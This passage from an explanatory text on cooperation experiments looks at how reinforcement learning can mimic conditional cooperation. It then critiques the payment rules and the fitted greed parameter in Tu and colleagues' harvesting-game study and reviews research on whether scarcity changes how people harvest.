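A player's own payoff also reflects other people's choices. In the experiment with eight neighbours, a cooperator earned exactly 7 cents per cooperating neighbour. A player who reacts to his income and one who reacts to his neighbours' cooperation are therefore responding to the same information, and their choices can look alike.

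A reinforcement learner can look like a conditional cooperator to an observer, even if he has never seen what his neighbours did. For example, a learner might face these payoffs with an aspiration of 3 cents per neighbour, a learning rate of 0.5 and a 50% chance of cooperating. That chance changes by the learning rate times the gap between payoff and aspiration, divided by the largest possible gap (7 cents) and multiplied by the room left to move (here 0.5). If he cooperates and two of his eight neighbours do too, he averages 1.75 cents per neighbour, and his chance of cooperating next time falls to 46%. If six do, he averages 5.25 cents and the chance rises to 58%.

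If he defects and six neighbours cooperate, he averages 7.5 cents, which encourages him to keep defecting, and his chance of cooperating falls to 34%. So his response to cooperative neighbours depends on his own last choice, as it does for moody conditional cooperators. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* makes this argument more generally, for learners who compare their income with an aspiration level and have no information about others. *Evolution of cooperation in a bimodal mixture of conditional cooperators* (2025) also treats Q-learners as "soft" conditional cooperators, and simulates what happens when "hard" ones, who follow a fixed rule, join them.

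In the example, a defector becomes less likely to cooperate as more of his neighbours do, but in the experiments his chance of cooperating was roughly constant. Some players may also care about fairness. To separate the remaining explanations on a network, an experimenter would have to hide some players' own earnings from them, as Burton-Chellew and Guérin did in the public goods game.

### Individual and group rewards in the harvesting game

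For *The emergence of cooperation from shared goals in the governance of common-pool resources* (2022), Tu and colleagues ran an online version of the harvesting game at Yunnan University in China and the University of California, Berkeley. Groups of 20 started with a half-full resource. The normalised extraction rates were 0.7 for cooperators and 1.1 for defectors, so the resource survives if more than 25% of players cooperate. Each player saw their own payoff, one neighbour's strategy and payoff, the share of neighbours who cooperated, and the resource level.

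Each session had two groups, which first played ten games for individual rewards. In the next ten games, only the group with the larger total harvest received money, which its members shared in proportion to their own harvests.

| | Individual rewards | Group rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators, China | about 0.2 | about 0.8 |
| Resource level that this share would sustain | 0 | 0.22 |
| Cooperators, United States | about 0.4 | about 0.6 |
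| Resource level that this share would sustain | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The resource levels in the table follow from the harvesting equation. Tu and colleagues report that players with individual rewards exhausted the resource, while those with group rewards sustained it. The American players with individual rewards were above the survival threshold on average, but so little of the resource would have remained that a few more defectors could exhaust it.

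Cooperation was clearly higher under group rewards, but the order of the games complicates the explanation. Individual rewards always came first, so players were more experienced by the time they played for group rewards. Experience usually lowers contributions in public goods games, but here it might have taught players that the resource runs out.

The payment rule matters more. In the instructions' example of individual rewards, 20 players share a fixed pot of $200 in proportion to their harvests. Each player gets $10 whether everyone cooperates or everyone defects, so restraint by the whole group preserves the resource but earns its members no extra money. The game for individual rewards was therefore a contest over shares, and harsher than an ordinary harvesting dilemma, in which all players gain from a healthy resource.

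Group rewards added a contest between the two groups. In a group of 20 cooperators, one defector would raise his share of the winning pot from $10 to about $15 while reducing the group's long-run harvest by about 4%. Defecting would lower his expected winnings only if that smaller harvest cut the group's chance of winning by more than a third. A drop that large is possible if the groups are evenly matched, but the incentive to cooperate then depends on competition as well as on a shared goal.

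The comparison between countries is based on three sessions at one university in each country, so it is weak evidence about national culture. The three sessions in China also used three different networks, while all the American players could interact with everyone. Tu and colleagues found no significant effect of the network, but with only one session per network they could have detected only a large one.

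### Fitting the greed parameter

Tu and colleagues describe the results with linear pairwise comparison, dx/dt = −wRx(1 − x), where the greed parameter w may change over time. They do not estimate w from individual decisions. They calculate the path of w that would maximise the players' average income, under assumptions that differ between the two reward schemes:

1. With individual rewards, players look only one unit of time ahead. The best path then has w = 1, and players copy higher earners.
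2. With group rewards, players look ahead to the end of the game, which lasts up to 40 units. The best path mostly has negative w at first, so players copy lower earners until cooperation is established.
3. After a critical time, nobody changes strategy any more. The critical time is the one that brings the calculated share of cooperators closest to the observed share.

For individual rewards, the critical times were 17, 14 and 8 in China and 1, 1 and 4 in the United States. For group rewards, they were 9, 11 and 9 in China and 4, 3 and 5 in the United States. Tu and colleagues call the fit extremely good.

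This fit depends largely on the critical time, when copying stops. Starting from half cooperators and a half-full resource, copying with w = 1 lowers cooperation to 41% after one unit of time, and if copying stops there, the model stays at about the 40% seen in the American games. In two of the three American sessions, the copying rule therefore operates for one unit of time out of 40, and the model keeps cooperation constant for the other 39. Any rule that lowered cooperation to 40% and kept it there would fit as well.

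If w could vary freely, it could match almost anything. Solving the copying equation for w gives

w = −(dx/dt)/(Rx(1 − x)),

so for any smooth path of cooperation between 0 and 1 there is a w that reproduces it, as long as some resource is left and the required w stays within its limits of −1 and 1. Take players who copy nobody and follow the linear resource-responsive rule, dx/dt = 1 − x − R. At x = 0.5 and R = 0.4, cooperation rises at the rate 0.1. Copying with w = −1 gives the same rate. A researcher who fitted w would conclude that these players prefer to imitate people with low incomes, although they look only at the resource.

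The linear resource-responsive rule predicts the Chinese result under group rewards. For extraction rates of 0.7 and 1.1, it settles at 79% cooperators and R = 0.21, with no adjustable parameters. But it predicts the same outcome whatever the reward scheme, and only about 20% cooperated with individual rewards. One close match therefore doesn't prove that players used this rule either. Identifying their rule would require relating each player's switches to what was on their screen, and varying what the screen showed, because income in this game equals R times the player's extraction rate, so players see their income and the resource fall at the same time.

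### Do people harvest less when little is left?

The resource-responsive models assume that scarcity makes people hold back. Players in the harvesting experiment watched the resource level throughout, yet with individual rewards most Chinese players kept defecting even as it ran out. However, nobody in this contest gained from saving the resource, and every game started at the same level, so the experiment was not designed to measure the effect of scarcity.

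In 2008 Elisa Osés-Eraso, Frederic Udina and Montserrat Viladrich-Grau reported a laboratory experiment on a common resource in which players responded to scarcity by taking less, whether nature or earlier users had caused it. The models assume this kind of response, but a smaller harvest is not enough to establish it, because in the harvesting game a player's harvest shrinks with the resource even if he never changes strategy. The relevant measure is the proportion he takes of what is left.

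*Resource scarcity and antisocial behavior* (2014), by Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann, reports an experiment with pastoralists in southern Namibia, some of whom came from areas with much poorer grazing than others. Participants could give up some of their own money to destroy part of another person's, and those from the area with poorer grazing did so more often. The experiment did not involve harvesting, and it compared people with different long-term experience instead of following the same people as a resource declined. But if long exposure to scarcity makes people more willing to harm their neighbours, it may also make them less willing to leave them any of the resource, as under the reversed linear rule, which exhausts it.
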